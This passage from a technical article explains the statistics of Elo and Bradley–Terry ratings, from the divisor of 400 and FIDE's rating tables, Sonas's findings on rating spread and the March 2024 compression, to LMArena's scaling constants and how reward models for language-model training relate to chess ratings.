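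If two players' performances vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 200 points, the variance of the difference is 200² + 200², or 80,000, and its standard deviation is √80,000, or 282.8 points. A 200-point favourite is therefore 0.71 standard deviations ahead, and the normal curve gives an expected score of 76.0%.

The logistic formula also gives 76.0% at 200 points. The two curves would agree exactly at that gap if the base-10 formula used a divisor of 399 instead of 400. The 400 is a round number that keeps Elo's unit almost unchanged when the logistic curve replaces the normal one. It depends on Elo's choice of 200, which was a convention rather than a measurement of chess results.

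At larger gaps the curves separate. The table compares the lower-rated player's expected score under each.

| Rating gap | Logistic curve, divisor 400 | Normal curve, standard deviation 282.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.0% | 36.2% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 600 | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 800 | 0.99% | 0.23% |

For rating differences of up to 200 points, the logistic and normal curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. At 400 points, the favourite's expected score is 90.9% under the logistic curve and 92.1% under the normal. At 800 points, the underdog can expect to win about one game in 100 under the logistic curve and about one in 430 under the normal.

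FIDE's regulations give the expected score in a table rather than a formula. The table lists 0.92 for rating gaps of 392 to 411 points and 1.0 for gaps over 735. The logistic formula gives 0.91 at 400 points, and its values round to 1.00 only once the gap reaches 920.

FIDE doesn't name the curve behind its table, but we can work it out from where the rounded values change. The table moves from 0.97 to 0.98 at 560 points, from 0.98 to 0.99 at 620, and from 0.99 to 1.0 at 736. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 2000/7, or 285.7 points, crosses 0.975, 0.985 and 0.995 at those same points. With a standard deviation of 200 times the square root of 2, or 282.8, it would cross them at 554, 614 and 729, which doesn't match the table. Whoever calculated the table probably used 10/7 as a convenient approximation of the square root of 2, since 2000/7 is 200 × 10/7.

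FIDE ratings and Arena scores use slightly different curves, although people call both Elo. A 99% score corresponds to a gap of 677 points in FIDE's table and 798 points under Arena's logistic formula.

FIDE's regulations also use the number 400, in a rule unrelated to the divisor in the logistic formula. When a player rated below 2650 meets an opponent whose rating differs by more than 400 points, FIDE treats the difference as exactly 400. A 2500 player who beats a 1900 player therefore has an expected score of 0.92 instead of 0.98, and gains 0.08 × K points instead of 0.02 × K.

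### The unit of the scale is noise

Elo defined one rating point as 1/200 of the standard deviation of a player's performance. The scale therefore measures the gap between two players relative to how much their results vary by luck. If results become less predictable, rating gaps shrink, even if the players' skill stays the same.

Preference data make this easy to see. Suppose that raters who read both responses prefer A to B 76% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 200 points. Now suppose that 30% of the votes come from people who click at random. A wins 76% of the careful votes and half of the random ones:

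0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.68

The recorded preference is now 68%, and the gap falls to about 132 points. The responses have not changed, and neither has the careful raters' opinion of them.

| Gap among careful raters | Gap when 30% of votes are random | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 69% |
| 200 | 132 | 66% |
| 400 | 226 | 57% |
| 800 | 292 | 37% |

Random votes shrink large rating gaps more than small ones. If 30% of votes are random, B wins half of those, or 15% of the total, even when every careful rater prefers A, so no gap can exceed 301 points. Multiplying the recorded gaps by a constant would therefore not recover the original ones.

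Random votes also break additivity. Suppose that careful raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with A 200 points above B and B 200 points above C. With random votes included, the recorded gaps are 132 points each, so the model predicts a gap of about 265 points between A and C. Direct votes between A and C would show only 226.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side can shrink the gap between two models' scores, as random voting can. Arena's older code does this by counting every vote twice, so that a win becomes two wins and a tie becomes one win for each side. Clayton explains in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* that the standard software could only handle wins and losses. Bai and colleagues instead discarded comparisons in which the rater was unsure which response was better. If 30 of 100 raters call a tie and the other 70 prefer A 76% of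 the time, the gap is 132 points when ties count as half a win for each side and 200 points when they are discarded.

Majority voting can also reduce noise. If each rater independently prefers A with probability 60%, single votes give a gap of 70 points. If we ask 11 raters about every comparison and record only the majority's choice, A wins 75% of the time and the gap becomes 194 points. If raters disagree for lasting reasons, more votes won't make them agree.

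Equal gaps from two datasets therefore need not mean equal differences between the items. Bai and colleagues found something similar when they measured Elo gaps between models of different sizes that they had trained to imitate a model given examples of helpful dialogue. The gaps were smaller than those an earlier Anthropic paper had found between similar models.

Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text. The earlier experiment used top-p sampling, which chooses each word only from the most probable candidates, and this one did not. They also suggest that the raters may have changed, or that the same raters may have come to expect more after working with better models. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Only a change in the responses would be a real difference between the models, because a change in the raters would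 alter the scale used to measure them.

### 174 points per unit of reward model score

Developers usually train reward models with the natural form of the Bradley–Terry formula, so a calibrated reward model's scores are in natural units. Scores from human votes between AI models are often in Elo points. To compare the two, Bai and colleagues convert differences in reward model score to Elo points by multiplying them by about 174.

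Their appendix shows where the number comes from. They fit Elo scores to crowdworkers' choices by maximum likelihood, after converting each Elo score E to natural units:

r = (ln(10)/400) × E ≈ E/174

This is the constant derived above, rounded up from 173.7. The main text's formula for the fraction of comparisons that a model wins is missing a minus sign. As printed, it implies that a model with a higher score wins less often. The appendix has the signs right, so the error doesn't affect the conversion.

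For example, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write an assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the best model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. That is a gap of 0.28 natural units, or 49 Elo points. A difference of 2 in reward model score is 347 Elo points, which implies that raters would choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time.

Bai and colleagues point out that win rates, Elo scores and reward model scores are mathematically interchangeable. They kept two scales mainly to avoid confusion, using Elo points for crowdworkers' choices and natural units for the reward model's predictions. The distinction turned out to be useful because the predictions didn't always match the choices.

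Bai and colleagues took several snapshots of a model during training, converted the reward model's scores for each snapshot into Elo points, and asked crowdworkers to choose between the snapshots' responses. The converted scores significantly overestimated the gaps that crowdworkers' choices produced, though the multiplication by 174 did not cause the error. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single responses to prepared prompts, while the crowdworkers had whole conversations with the snapshots. When the reward model scored those conversations instead, its predictions were considerably closer.

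Bai and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that score differences may not add up. If one response scores 2 above a second, and the second scores 2 above a third, they would expect the gap between the first and third in actual votes to be less than 4. Random votes would produce a shortfall in this direction, as in the example with A, B and C, but Bai and colleagues don't test whether that was the cause here.

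### The missing base in Arena's description

A conversion is easy to get wrong when a description leaves out one of the constants. A post by LMArena, the company that grew out of LMSYS's Chatbot Arena project, describes extending the Bradley–Terry model to systems with several parts. It gives the probability of a win as the plain logistic function of the score gap, so the scores are in natural units. According to the post, LMArena normally reports the scores after "multiplying them by 400 and adding 1000", to put them in the same range as chess ratings.

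Taken literally, this would make one natural unit equal to 400 points instead of 173.7. A 400-point gap would mean odds of 2.72 to 1.

| Gap in Arena score | Usual Elo formula | Post taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 73.1% |

Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't affect the fitted model, and LMArena calls the transformation "purely cosmetic". But a reader who sees only the published scores has to reverse the multiplication, which requires knowing the constant LMArena used.

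The older code settles the question for the years when LMSYS ran the site. Logistic regression, the standard method that the code uses for the batch fit, normally represents a comparison by entering +1 for one model and −1 for the other. Clayton, who sped up this code, describes it in that form and leaves out both the base and the 400. The code itself enters +ln(10) and −ln(10). The fitted probability is then

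p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ln(10) × gap)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap))

The fitted scores are therefore base-10 logarithms, and multiplying them by 400 gives ordinary Elo points. A 400-point gap means the higher-rated side has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. The post's description matches these scores, but its formula is for scores in natural units. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints a version of the calculation from Arena's public notebook, with the same base, divisor and ln(10).

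There is also evidence that the published leaderboard used this code. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, the user eduagarcia asked why the leaderboard of 29 March 2024 didn't quite match the scores he had calculated. A maintainer replied that the data and settings were the same. The fitting procedure had stopped slightly too early on their machine, so Claude 3 Opus had 1254.64 points instead of 1254.40.

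On that leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus was 54 points ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model in the same family. The correct formula predicts that Opus would get 57.8% of the votes, counting each tie as half a vote. Someone who followed the post literally would get 53.4% and conclude that visitors could barely tell the two models apart.

The opposite mistake exaggerates differences. Suppose a researcher fits scores in natural units, multiplies them by 400 and publishes them as Elo ratings. A model that is truly preferred to another 73% of the time would be rated 400 points higher, and readers who applied the usual formula would expect it to be preferred 91% of the time.

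LMArena has since replaced the old code with a package called Arena-Rank, which it says produces all its current leaderboards. Neither its announcement nor the package's page gives the base, but the uncertainties in a sample leaderboard on that page suggest that the usual constant still applies.

The sample lists ten models with the variance of each score. For a model with n votes against well-matched opponents and no ties, the variance is about 4/n in natural units, so we can estimate n if we know how many points make a unit. At 400 points per unit, the ten models would need about 410,000 appearances in total. Judging by its name, the dataset has about 140,000 votes, and with two models per vote, that gives only 280,000 appearances across all its models. At 173.7 points per unit, the ten models would need about 78,000 appearances, which is within that total.

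Ties reduce the variance, so both estimates are somewhat too high. But even if a third of the votes were ties, the literal reading could be correct only if these ten models took up nearly every place in the dataset.

A more direct check is to find pairs of models about 100 points apart and count the votes between them. The higher-rated models should win about 64% of those votes if the usual formula applies, and about 56% if one natural unit is 400 points. A few hundred votes are usually enough to tell which is right.

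## How well the Elo curve predicts chess results

According to the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above their opponent should score 76%. We can test this by collecting games with a 200-point gap and working out the percentage the favourites scored. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE on ratings, has run this kind of test several times since 2011, using game records FIDE gave him. Each time, favourites scored less than predicted, and the shortfall has grown.

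### Five sixths of the gap

In *The Elo rating system* (2011), Sonas analysed 1.54 million games from October 2007 to August 2010, virtually every game that FIDE rated in that period. In the 3,180 games with a rating gap of exactly 240 points, FIDE's table predicted that favourites would score 80%, but they scored about 76%, which is the table's prediction for a gap of 200 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard error for that many games is less than one percentage point.

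When players were 180 points apart, their results matched what the Elo curve predicts for a gap of 150, and the same ratio of five sixths held throughout the data. When Sonas multiplied every gap by five sixths, the Elo curve matched the results closely. This is equivalent to changing the divisor in the formula from 400 to 480.

The shape of the relationship between rating difference and score depends on which games we count. When Sonas kept only games between players rated at least 2200, which removed over 80% of the data, the results followed a straight line. He had recommended replacing the Elo curve with a straight line in 2002, and he later attributed that advice to having studied only strong players.

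The shortfall was larger in later games. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) examines 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 in which a player rated 1900–1999 met one rated 1400–1499. The favourites scored 86.6%, while FIDE expected 92%. FIDE capped every favourite's expected score at 92%. Without the cap, its table gives 96% for a gap of 500 points, which would make the shortfall even larger.

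In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) found that players rated 200 points above their opponents scored only 68% in games from the five years up to 2023.

| Games | Rating gap | Predicted score | Actual score | Gap that would predict the actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | 240 | 80% | 76% | 200 |
| 2017–2019, 1900s against 1400s | 401–599 | 92% (capped) | 86.6% | about 320 |
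| Five years to 2023 | 200 | 76% | 68% | about 130 |

Sonas also compared players by their results against opponents rated near 1400. Players rated near 1000 performed as if rated 1144, and those rated near 2000 performed as if rated 1731, a gap of 587 points instead of 1,000. He found much the same against other opponents, and concluded that between 1000 and 2000 the real differences in strength were about 60% of the differences in published ratings.

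Players rated near 1600 did worse than predicted against weaker opponents and better than predicted against stronger ones. This pattern means that the ratings were too spread out, not that any one group was overrated.

A player could take advantage of this by choosing tournaments carefully. Sonas gives the example of a player rated 1950 with K = 20. If he performed as players of his rating usually do, he would lose about 12 rating points in ten games against opponents about 200 points weaker, and gain about 9 in ten games against opponents about 200 points stronger.

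Sonas also found that the shortfall varied with rating. It was largest among players rated 1400–1800 and much smaller among masters. Ken Regan, a computer scientist and chess master interviewed in Krunic's *Changes in FIDE Chess Ratings in 2024* (2024), says the system requires a 1658 player to have the same odds against a 1398 player as a 2658 player has against a 2398 player.

*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) also found a fairly small error among strong players, using about 2.1 million games played since 1990 between players rated at least 2000. The Elo formula ignores which player has White and moves first. White scored about 4 percentage points more than predicted, an advantage worth 35 rating points. The formula also overestimated how well favourites would score. In Berg's fitted model, this overestimate cancels the advantage of moving first once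 a favourite playing White is rated 417 points above the opponent.

### How errors in ratings produce a shortfall

Even if the formula were exactly right for players' true strengths, it could still give wrong predictions from their published ratings, which are only estimates. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) makes this point by asking whether a chess player who sees a low rating before a match should conclude that he will play worse.

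As in Szczecinski's simulation, errors in ratings exaggerate the gaps between players. We can calculate by how much. If true ratings vary with variance V, independent errors have variance E and both follow bell curves, then for two players picked at random

expected true gap = published gap × V / (V + E)

The difference between two players' ratings has twice the true variance and twice the error variance of one player's rating, so the ratio of true variance to total variance stays the same. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points and errors have a standard deviation of 90, that ratio is 40,000 / (40,000 + 8,100), or 0.83. A published gap of 240 points then corresponds to an average true gap of about 200.

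The favourites would score about 74% on average, rather than the 76% that a 200-point gap implies. The true gaps vary around 200 points, and the curve flattens as the gap grows, so favourites who are really 300 points ahead raise the average by less than those who are only 100 points ahead lower it.

The 90 points in this example were chosen to reproduce Sonas's five sixths. The calculation shows one possible cause of the shortfall, but doesn't prove that it was the actual cause.

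Luck in recent games probably causes too little rating error to explain the ratio of 0.6 that Sonas later found. At K = 20, it makes a rating fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 42 points, which would give a ratio of 0.96 in the same example. A ratio of 0.6 would require errors with a standard deviation of 163 points, or more if true ratings varied by more than 200 points.

Berg also analysed nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900, in which the favourites did better than the formula predicted. In his model, a 3400 program playing White against a 3200 program performs as if it were 119 points stronger than its rating, and moving first accounts for only about 39 of those points. Random error in the ratings should have made the favourites do worse than predicted, so for these programs either the curve is wrong or something else has made the gaps between their ratings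 too small.

### Newcomers and juniors

Ratings that are too spread out should partly correct themselves. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) notes that ratings drift when the formula's expected scores are wrong. Favourites who keep scoring less than expected therefore lose points to the underdogs, and the gaps narrow. The excess spread can persist and grow only if something keeps pushing the ratings apart.

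Sonas mainly blames the way FIDE calculated first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, players whose first rating was between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, so their first ratings were probably too low. Players who started above 2000 lost points, although many of them must have been young and improving. A first rating based on a few games depends heavily on luck, and FIDE gave those games too much weight.

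At first, newcomers with low ratings took points from established players, and newcomers with high ratings lost roughly as many to them. From 2015, far more players started near the bottom, and the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199. These newcomers took points from their opponents, who became underrated and took points from others in turn. Players at the top mostly play each other, so the losses reached them last. Sonas calls the result deflation, or more precisely a "downward expansion" of the ratings.

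Juniors add to the problem because they improve faster than their ratings rise. A high K-factor helps a junior's rating catch up in games against adults. But when two juniors with K = 40 play each other, one gains the points the other loses, so their combined rating stays the same even if both are improving.

The number of masters fits this explanation. Every January from 2010 to 2024, FIDE's list contained between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, even though the total number of players grew enormously. It would be surprising if almost none of the new players had reached master strength.

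Changing the formula's divisor to 480 wouldn't solve this, because ratings adjust to whatever formula a federation uses. With a larger divisor, the same win rate corresponds to a larger rating gap, so players' ratings would spread further apart. Sonas expected FIDE to end up with the same problem again.

### The compression of March 2024

FIDE changed the ratings instead. On 1 March 2024 it gave every player rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time increase of

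0.4 × (2000 − rating)

FIDE's rating increase moved a player rated 1000 up to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700 and one rated 1950 to 1970. It kept everyone in the same order but shrank the gaps between ratings below 2000 to 60%. According to TarjeiJS's *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, the increase affected about 85% of all players. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400 and began adding two imaginary draws to newcomers' results, to keep them from starting with such low ratings.

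Sonas had tested the plan by applying the compression to the January 2022 ratings and recalculating them with the games people played over the next two years. The compression removed about two thirds of the favourites' shortfall, and compressing by half as much removed about one third. Some of the shortfall remained, mainly because the plan didn't directly change ratings above 2000.

The benefit may also wear off. Compression raises accurate low ratings along with those that were low because of bad luck. The accurately rated players will tend to fall back, and luck in new games will again make some ratings too high or too low. Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter and member of FIDE's Technical Commission, objected before the change that it would undo past deflation without preventing more, since talented juniors would still take rating points from established players.

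The direct check is to repeat Sonas's count on games played since March 2024. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025), a chess coach who writes as vladchess instead tracked the average rating. He found that it fell by about one point a month up to June 2025, while about 3,500 new players joined each month. This is weak evidence about the formula, because newcomers who enter below the average lower it even if their ratings are accurate.

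His earlier analysis in *FIDE rating changes* (2024) is more informative about newcomers. Players who joined in the first seven months after the change had an average rating of 1571. The average for a comparable group from 2023 would have been 1599 after compression. The two imaginary draws should have raised the newer group's average, but it was 28 points lower. However, the two groups may have differed in strength.

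In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, which FIDE's Technical Commission posted in 2025, Milvang (2024) assumes that results match the table after the compression. His data can't confirm this, because all 7.67 million games were played before the compression, between January 2016 and April 2023. He compressed the old ratings in his calculations, by an amount that grew each month to allow for deflation, and fitted separate curves for wins by White and Black.

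Milvang's fitted model suggests that the table should work better at lower ratings. Averaged over both colours, a 200-point favourite scores 76% when the two players' ratings average 1700, as the formula predicts, but 73% when they average 2300. The lower score at 2300 agrees with Sonas's expectation that favourites would still score less than predicted where FIDE left the ratings unchanged. The good fit at 1700 is weaker evidence for the table, because Milvang had adjusted those ratings to undo the stretching.

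### The 400-point rule

For very large rating gaps, FIDE's 400-point rule caps the favourite's expected score at 92%. In Sonas's first dataset, players who were 700 to 900 points ahead scored between 98% and 100%. Because of the cap, they could gain 5 to 10 rating points from every ten such games, and Sonas saw no good reason to keep the rule.

By 2024 he had changed his mind. He compared favourites' scores over time in the games where the rule matters, those with rating gaps of at least 412 points. In 2010 and 2011, favourites rated 2400–2799 scored over 95% in about 17,000 such games, closer to the uncapped table's 96.1% than to the cap. Their score fell to 94.2% in 2016–2017 and 92.1% in 2022–2023, almost exactly the cap. Favourites rated below 2400 averaged 92% or less in every period he examined.

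The cap had come to predict results fairly well because it offset part of the stretching. It may also have caused some of the stretching, as a reader commented under Sonas's 2011 article. Whenever a strong player scores more than 92% against much weaker opponents, the cap raises the player's rating, which may already have been accurate.

FIDE has changed the rule repeatedly. From January 2022, it let a player benefit from the rule only once per tournament, to stop strong players from collecting points in weak events. *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system* (Smerdon, 2023) estimates that about 24,000 players lost points because of this restriction. FIDE lifted it with the compression in March 2024.

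On 1 October 2025, FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had triggered the change, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. Nakamura was trying to qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger, and had gained nine points from 11 wins over much weaker opponents.

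Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations beforehand. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports some relevant data from Sonas. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600–2799 played 199 games against opponents rated below 2000 and scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The cap predicts 92%. The uncapped table predicts 98% for the smallest rating gaps in this group and 100% for gaps above 735 points. The standard error is at most 1.3 percentage points, so the result is clearly above the capped prediction and probably below the uncapped one.

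Suppose a grandmaster with K = 10 plays 13 such games and scores 12.5, which is about the usual rate. With the cap, the expected score is about 12 and the grandmaster gains 5 points. Without it, the expected score is close to 13 and the grandmaster loses 5 points. Two players rated 2649 and 2650 can therefore have identical results, yet one gains points and the other loses them. Sonas suggested that capping the gap at 500 or 600 points, for an expected score of 96% or 98%, would have matched the results a little better.

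In 2026 FIDE removed the incentive behind the change. The Indian Express' *World Cup spots reduced, rating qualification scrapped* reports that players can no longer qualify for the Candidates by rating alone. FIDE's rating changes that year concerned the length of games. In January, it allowed some events with 45 minutes per player, plus 30 seconds a move, to count towards standard ratings. Hindustan Times' *Shorter time controls to be eligible for standard ratings, norms* describes a later resolution that extended this to events in which nobody is rated above 2400.

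A given rating gap may give the favourite less of an advantage in shorter games. In Sonas's data, favourites who were 500 points ahead scored about 85% in standard chess, 83% in rapid and 82% in blitz, the fastest form. FIDE keeps separate ratings for the three. If faster games are less predictable, counting more of them as standard chess will also lower favourites' scores in that category.

### Different pools and eras

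We can test the formula only on games that have been played, so the tests can't show how to compare players who never meet. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program, notes that humans and programs had played too few official games against each other to connect their ratings accurately. A program rated 3200 among programs might not be 400 points stronger than a human rated 2800.

Countries pose a milder version of this problem. Players from India and Germany do meet, so in principle they belong to one pool, but they mostly play compatriots. Only international games can show that one country's ratings are too high or too low overall, and the correction then spreads slowly through the players who took part. Before the compression, the average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India. Milvang wrote that it was impossible to tell whether this difference was real.

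Vladchess compared FIDE's ratings with those of the Universal Rating System, which uses six years of games at all speeds and gives recent ones more weight. By this comparison, among roughly 220,000 players with both ratings, FIDE underrated those from Sri Lanka and India the most. The two systems share many games, so this isn't an independent measurement of strength, but it suggests that players with equal FIDE ratings can differ in strength between countries.

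Comparisons between eras are harder because players from different eras may never meet. A player with a long career can link them, but that player's own strength changes. Sonas noted in 2009 that 33 players were rated above 2700, up from six fifteen years earlier and one thirty years earlier. Better play or rating inflation could explain the increase, and ratings alone can't separate the two.

When ratings below 2000 were compressed in March 2024, a player rated 1700 in February rose to 1820 without playing a game. The rules for converting a rating gap into an expected percentage score stayed the same, although the gaps below 2000 had shrunk by 40%. So even in chess, a 200-point gap corresponds to a 76% score only for players and periods whose results match that figure.

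## How reward models differ from chess ratings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to train systems on tasks for which nobody had written a scoring rule, such as making a simulated robot do backflips. A rater watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. From these choices, a neural network learned to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour, and the robot's control program learned to increase that reward. Learning the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

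"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compares reward to a chess rating. The gap between two clips' total rewards estimates the probability that a rater chooses one over the other, just as the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the probability that one beats the other.

When developers apply the method to language models, the items are responses instead of clips. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y when the prompt is x. Each comparison then has a *loss*, a number that training reduces:

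−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response is one natural unit ahead, and 1.31 when it is one unit behind. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the comparison, so the scores that minimize the total loss are the maximum-likelihood scores.

Much of this matches chess. The gap between two scores is the natural log of the odds, and multiplying it by about 174 gives Elo points. If p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − p, the same factor as in the Elo update for a win. Christiano and colleagues also counted a tie as half a choice for each clip, just as a draw in chess gives each player half a point.

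A chess game changes only the two players' ratings, while a comparison between two responses changes the weights of a network that scores every response, including those no rater has seen.

### One comparison per response

A chess player faces many opponents, and so does an AI model on a leaderboard. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that each response in a typical reward model dataset appears in only one comparison. A dataset of 100,000 responses therefore has 50,000 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each of N responses would take on the order of N log N comparisons, which is over a million for a dataset of this size.

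Rating each response individually, as chess players are rated, would fail. Each pair of responses would form a separate pool in which the winner had a perfect record, so no finite scores would fit the comparisons best.

A reward model infers the score from the text. Sports analysts do something similar when they rate a new team by its players or its funding before it has played. In 1973, the statistician Springall proposed a version in which an item's score is a weighted sum of its known features.

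Suppose we have 1,000 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair differ only in whether they cite a source, and raters prefer the one with a source in 800 pairs. No response appears twice, but we can estimate the effect of citing a source from all 1,000 pairs, as we would estimate a chess player's rating from 1,000 games. The weight that best fits these preferences is the log-odds of 80%, or 1.39. We can now use it to score a response that no rater has seen, provided citing a source matters as much there as it did in the data.

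A neural network can learn more complicated features from the text. Sun and colleagues study reward models that start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, and convert it into a score with a small network. They prove that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true score depends smoothly on the embedding and few comparisons are very lopsided. The score gaps then become accurate too, so many comparisons between similar texts can replace repeated comparisons of the same text.

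The proof justifies the method in principle, but developers can't use it to work out how much data they need. In one version of the result, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures how smooth the true score is, and d is the length of the embedding. With s = 2 and d = 100, a thousand times as many comparisons would reduce the bound by only about 13%, and the logarithmic factors omitted here would cancel even that reduction. Real reward models presumably do much better than the bound.

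Large score gaps are also harder to estimate than small ones. The logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so the same small error in a predicted probability corresponds to an error in the score gap about 25 times larger at 99% than at 50%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

### Keeping only the order

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers may not need the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model is used to find the best response, it only has to put the responses in the right order, and the sizes of the gaps between their scores don't matter.

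One alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary classifier that predicts, from a single response, whether that response won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning then serve as the score. This is close to ranking chess players by win percentage, which ignores the strength of their opponents. The problem is less serious for reward models because a response is usually compared with another response that the same model wrote to the same prompt, so all responses to a prompt face opponents of similar strength on average.

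Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in over 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts from Anthropic. They used existing reward models, which they call "golden", in place of human raters. Each newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and a golden model scored that response.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A label was wrong if the simulated rater chose the response with the lower golden score. Error rates in these tests ranged from 5% to 38%.

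The simulated raters made their errors according to a logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry formula was correct for these data. Its weaker results must have come from the difficulty of learning from limited and noisy comparisons, or from details of the training. We can't tell from this experiment which method would do better with human raters, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

### No common zero across prompts

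Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the reward model learns how much better one response is than another to that prompt. The data don't determine how a response to one prompt should score relative to a response to a different prompt. For example, adding 10 to the scores of both responses to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preference between them, because that prediction depends only on the difference between their scores.

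| | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, chosen response | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Prompt 1, rejected response | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2, chosen response | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Prompt 2, rejected response | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| Total loss | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The gaps are still 1 and 2, so the losses are still 0.31 and 0.13. But the rejected response to the second prompt now scores far above the chosen response to the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states that in general, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every preference probability unchanged.

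Each prompt is like a separate pool of chess players who never play anyone outside it. The network still scores every response, and similar prompts will probably get similar offsets. But these offsets come from the network's design and training, and raters have not tested them by comparing responses to different prompts.

Subtracting the overall average from all scores doesn't remove the differences in offset between prompts, because it shifts every prompt's scores by the same amount. A developer who keeps only responses that score above 1, for example, may be selecting prompts with high offsets instead of good responses. Comparing two AI models by their average reward is safer if both answer the same prompts, since each prompt's offset then cancels.

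The 2017 experiments were closer to Elo in this respect. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare clips that generally began in different situations, so the comparisons linked those situations in a common pool. Only the overall level of the rewards was arbitrary, so they set the average to zero.

Sun and colleagues propose linking prompts in a similar way, by asking raters to compare responses to different prompts. Their main reason is that such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to recognise. In one of their examples, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts also produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar.

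However, golden reward models supplied those labels too. If their developers trained them on comparisons within prompts, as is usual, their own scores had no common zero across prompts either. Human raters might also struggle to decide whether a good poem is better than a correct proof. The test was to choose among 500 responses to one prompt, so it couldn't show whether scores for different prompts had become comparable.

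### Random answers and chess upsets

Christiano and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry formula in one way that has no counterpart in Elo. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, with each clip equally likely. The probability of choosing the first clip is then

0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05

| Gap in natural units | Usual formula | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
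| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 94.9% |

The predicted probability that a person prefers the better clip can't exceed 95%, however large the gap between the two clips' scores. Those are odds of 19 to 1, which the usual formula would convert to a gap of 2.94 natural-log units, or about 511 Elo points.

The change accounts for mistakes that raters make at a constant rate, such as pressing the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. In a chess upset, by contrast, the underdog really won the game, perhaps because the favourite blundered, and such wins become rarer as the rating gap grows. In Sonas's first dataset, favourites with very large leads scored well above 95%, which this formula would rule out.

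A chess upset and a random answer from a rater also require different corrections. Suppose the reward model puts one clip 7 units ahead and the rater chooses the other. Under the usual formula, the slope of the loss has size 0.999, almost the largest possible, as it would after a huge upset in chess. With the random-answer term, the size is only 0.016. About 98% of such choices would be random answers, so they provide very little evidence about the clips.

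Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and they don't report measuring the rate. They tested removing several other parts of their method but not this assumption, so we don't know how much it helped. The standard reward-model loss for language models leaves it out, so random answers shrink the gaps between scores.

### A score to be increased

A chess rating summarises the results of games that players mostly play for other reasons. Some players choose events to gain points, but nobody redesigns a player to maximise a rating. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers adjust a language model to raise the scores it gets from a reward model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

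To keep the language model from changing too much, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. Write π₀(y) for the original model's probability of giving response y to some prompt, and π(y) for the trained model's. Training then maximises the average, over the trained model's responses, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

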